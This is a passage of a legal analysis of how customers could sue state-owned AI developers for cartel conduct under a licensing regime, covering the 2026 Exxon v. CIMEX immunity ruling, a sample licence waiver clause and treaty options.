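NOPEC would abrogate immunity (remove it by statute) expressly, by amending the FSIA. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can also abrogate immunity without mentioning it.

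Cuba took over Exxon's refinery and more than a hundred service stations in 1960 and gave them to state-owned companies. In 1969 a US commission valued Exxon's claim at more than $70 million, but Exxon had no good way to sue. In 1996, after Cuba shot down two unarmed planes, Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act. It lets Americans sue "any person" who traffics in property that Cuba confiscated, and defines a person to include "any agency or instrumentality of a foreign state." Presidents suspended the right to sue from 1996 until May 2, 2019. Exxon sued that day for more than $1 billion, including interest and treble damages.

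The lower courts held that Exxon still had to satisfy an exception in the FSIA. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Corporación CIMEX, S. A. (Cuba)* (2026) reversed them by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh gave four reasons for finding that the Helms-Burton Act itself removes the immunity of Cuban state companies:

1. Congress created a right to sue and expressly applied it to foreign instrumentalities.
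2. The same Act tightened the embargo on Cuba. Exxon's only plausible FSIA exceptions require a commercial link to the United States, and the embargo forbids most such links, so applying the FSIA would nearly cancel the right to sue.
3. The Act treats these suits as ordinary federal cases, under a different jurisdictional statute from the one that governs FSIA cases.
4. The President can suspend the suits, much as the State Department decided questions of immunity before 1976.

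Justice Kagan argued in dissent that a right to sue is separate from the removal of immunity, and that Congress had supplied only the right to sue. The Act amends the FSIA's rules on seizing property but does not mention immunity from suit. An early draft had removed that immunity, but Congress dropped the provision after the Justice Department objected. The Act would also be useful without removing immunity, because it was aimed mainly at private investors who did business with confiscated property.

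Kagan's reading seems closer to the text. The majority's second reason would be its best, but the trial court had found that Exxon's claim against one of the companies fit the commercial activity exception. Kavanaugh's opinion also leaves open whether state companies from countries other than Cuba lose their immunity under the Act. Kagan pointed out that the definition of "person" treats all state companies alike, so if the first reason were enough, that question would already be settled.

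### The Sherman Act's definition of "person"

The customers might now argue that the Sherman Act removes A's immunity in the same way. Brett and Evans (2026), in *Exxon v. CIMEX and the Erosion of Foreign Sovereign Immunity*, expect antitrust plaintiffs to try this argument, and note that the Chinese state-owned Irico Group already faces a multibillion-dollar judgment for fixing the price of cathode-ray tubes. They add that the argument may fail, and that it is stronger for statutes passed after the FSIA.

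It should fail for two reasons. The Sherman Act defines "person" to include corporations that exist under the laws of any foreign country, which covers A, but the definition does not mention states or their instrumentalities. Kavanaugh also distinguished the Helms-Burton Act from a "general" right to sue, to which the FSIA still applies, and antitrust victims' right to sue is general.

His other reasons do not help the customers either. The commercial activity exception lets them sue A over the price floor, so the FSIA does not cancel their remedy. The antitrust statutes do not distinguish these suits from FSIA cases or let the President suspend them. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, when foreign states had nearly absolute immunity and nobody would have read the word "corporations" as removing it.

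### Drafting an AI cartel statute

After *CIMEX*, Congress could remove immunity in AI cases just by creating a right to sue and naming foreign instrumentalities as defendants, but it would do better to follow NOPEC and amend the FSIA. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Says Helms-Burton Abrogates Foreign Sovereign Immunity* explains that the FSIA supplies personal jurisdiction only when one of its own exceptions applies. If another statute removes the immunity, the plaintiff must find another basis for personal jurisdiction. A new FSIA exception would avoid this problem.

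The statute should also deal with seizure separately, because the Supreme Court treated immunity from suit and immunity from execution as different questions. Exxon could therefore win its billion-dollar claim and still have no property it may legally seize. To prevent this, the statute should amend both of the FSIA's lists of property. It should also name comity along with the other defences, and state that a foreign order is no defence to an agreement with a competitor unless the order required that agreement.

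Deciding who may sue is harder. If only the Attorney General can sue, diplomatic concerns may prevent every case, but if customers can sue freely, their suits may disrupt international negotiations. The Helms-Burton Act lets private parties sue but allows the President to suspend that right for six months at a time, and Presidents renewed the suspension for 23 years. Congress could instead allow a single six-month suspension, with published reasons, and then let the case proceed.

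### Terms for the licence

A licence could achieve much of this without legislation. The FSIA recognises explicit waivers of immunity, and a state or instrumentality cannot simply withdraw one after a dispute begins. Banks and bondholders often insist on such waivers when they lend to governments.

A waiver of immunity from suit does not necessarily cover seizure of property, and a creditor can freeze property before judgment only if the waiver explicitly allows it. A company can usually waive only its own immunity, so its government has to sign separately. Because the customers are not parties to the licence, the licence must say that they can rely on it.

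The main advantage of arbitration is that more than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. No comparable treaty covers American court judgments. The Supreme Court allowed arbitrators to decide antitrust claims under international contracts in *Mitsubishi Motors v. Soler Chrysler-Plymouth* (1985). But in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013) it enforced a clause that made each merchant arbitrate alone, even though proving the antitrust claim would cost a merchant more than it could win. A licensee could put a similar clause in its subscription contracts. Bills introduced in September 2025, S. 2799 and H.R. 5350, would end mandatory arbitration of antitrust claims. Until something like them passes, the licence should let customers choose whether to arbitrate.

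A short clause might read as follows:

1. *Competition.* The licensee will not agree with another licensee on prices, sales, capacity or release dates, unless a written safety rule of the licensing body requires that agreement. This licence does not exempt any conduct from competition law.
2. *Waiver.* In any competition claim by a customer or public authority, the licensee irrevocably waives immunity from suit, from the freezing of its property before judgment and from seizure afterwards. If a state owns most of the licensee, directly or through other companies, the state will file the same waiver for its own commercial property.
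3. *Service.* The licensee will keep an agent in every country where it sells and accepts delivery to that agent as valid service.
4. *Government orders.* The licensee will file any government order that limits its prices or output within 14 days of receiving it. It may not rely on an order that it failed to file.
5. *Arbitration.* A customer may take a competition claim to arbitration instead of court and recover its actual loss with interest. The licensee may not require a customer to arbitrate.
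6. *Guarantee.* The licensee will provide a bank guarantee worth 10% of its yearly sales, payable on a final judgment or award.
7. *Scope.* Customers and competition authorities may enforce this clause, and it continues to bind the licensee if its owners change.

The fifth term leaves out treble damages because foreign courts may refuse to enforce them.

This clause makes the most difference to Licensee A. The customers would no longer have to show that the capacity cap had a "direct effect" under the FSIA, though they would still have to satisfy the FTAIA. They could ask a judge to freeze A's American bank accounts at the start of the case. If A moved its cash home, they could still collect on the guarantee from a bank. If A sold $1 billion a year to Americans, the $100 million guarantee on those sales would cover one year's overcharge on them but not treble damages. A could still raise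 the act of state defence, since a judge might not let the parties waive a rule that protects the executive's control of foreign policy.

Licensee B probably has no immunity to waive, but with the clause the customers would not have to argue about whether B is an organ of its state. The service term would also save them some trouble. B's holding company has signed nothing, so the customers could not reach its property unless the licensing body made the company sign too.

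The waiver could matter even for C, a private company, because a court judges state ownership on the day of the complaint, and C's government could buy 51% of C the week before. The last term is meant to stop such a purchase from giving C immunity, although no court seems to have ruled on a waiver by a company that had no immunity when it signed.

The filing rule matters more to C. If C filed its quota before the four companies met, it has good evidence that the order was real, but the order does not excuse C for observing a stricter cap. If C never filed the quota, an arbitrator would probably hold C to its promise and ignore the quota. An American judge might still consider it, because the compulsion defence exists partly to protect C's government, which promised nothing. C's government might also forbid C to file the order. The licensing body could then suspend C's licence without suing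 anyone or seizing anything.

Some governments would refuse to sign the clause, so the regime's founders might have to accept a weaker waiver to bring in an important country. If so, they should keep the guarantee and give up the government's own waiver first, because the customers can usually sue the company alone.

### What a treaty could do

The licensing regime would need a treaty anyway, and that treaty could include a competition clause. The Pacific trade agreement known as the CPTPP and the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada offer a useful model, because both require each member to give its courts jurisdiction over claims against foreign state-owned companies for their commercial activities in its territory. Both also require members to have competition laws, but they exclude their competition chapters from dispute settlement, so other members can do little more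 than complain if a government ignores a cartel.

The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty is enforceable as federal law only if it was meant to take effect by itself or Congress has passed a statute to implement it. Otherwise the customers could not sue under a treaty clause in American courts.

A second possibility is a common enforcer, such as a unit of the licensing body with power to fine developers. It would already have each developer's computing figures, and it could examine all four licensees in one investigation. Governments have been reluctant to create such a body. The Havana Charter of 1948 would have set up a world trade organisation able to investigate restrictive practices by private and public companies, but the US Congress never approved it. World Trade Organization members dropped talks on competition in 2004.

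The governments that own A and B would also want seats on the body. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, used its position to drive non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening market. To avoid a similar conflict of interest, the investigators should not answer to delegates from states that own developers. The treaty must also specify whether the new enforcer replaces national authorities or works alongside them. If it replaces them, American customers could lose their right to treble damages and have to rely on a regulator that has never brought a case.

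The third possibility is an express exemption for some agreements, for which shipping offers a precedent. A 1974 United Nations code allowed groups of shipping lines to set common rates and share cargo, and reserved a large part of the trade for the lines of the countries at each end of a route. The European Union exempted these groups from its cartel rules until 2008, when it decided that the exemption brought customers too little benefit. In the United States, the Shipping Act of 1984 still exempts ocean carriers' agreements from antitrust law if the carriers file them with a federal commission.

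An exemption for AI could be much narrower. It might cover a limit on computing power that the member governments had adopted for a stated safety reason, and expire after a year unless they renewed it. S. 5105 would let companies write their own restriction and send in a notice, whereas a treaty could require the licensing body to decide before a restriction took effect. The exemption should not cover prices, because no plausible safety rule needs a minimum subscription fee.

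| Treaty term | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition clause | Probably needs an act of Congress | Adds little to Article 101 | Needs an act of Parliament |
| Common enforcer | Leaves the Sherman Act in force unless Congress says otherwise | Cannot remove the treaty ban on cartels | Leaves the 1998 Act in force unless Parliament changes it |
| Express exemption | Congress can grant it | Cannot override Article 101 | Parliament can grant it |

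The European entries follow from Article 101's place in the EU's founding treaties, which rank above the agreements the EU makes with other countries. A licensee with a valid US exemption could therefore still be fined in the EU. It would have a stronger defence there if the safety rule actually required the limit, for the same reason that C's quota could offer protection.

The worst choice would be a treaty that does not mention competition. D would argue that the regime implies an exemption, A would call the price floor part of an arrangement between governments, and judges would have to guess what the drafters meant. The drafters can prevent most of this by stating that a licence does not approve any agreement between licensees.
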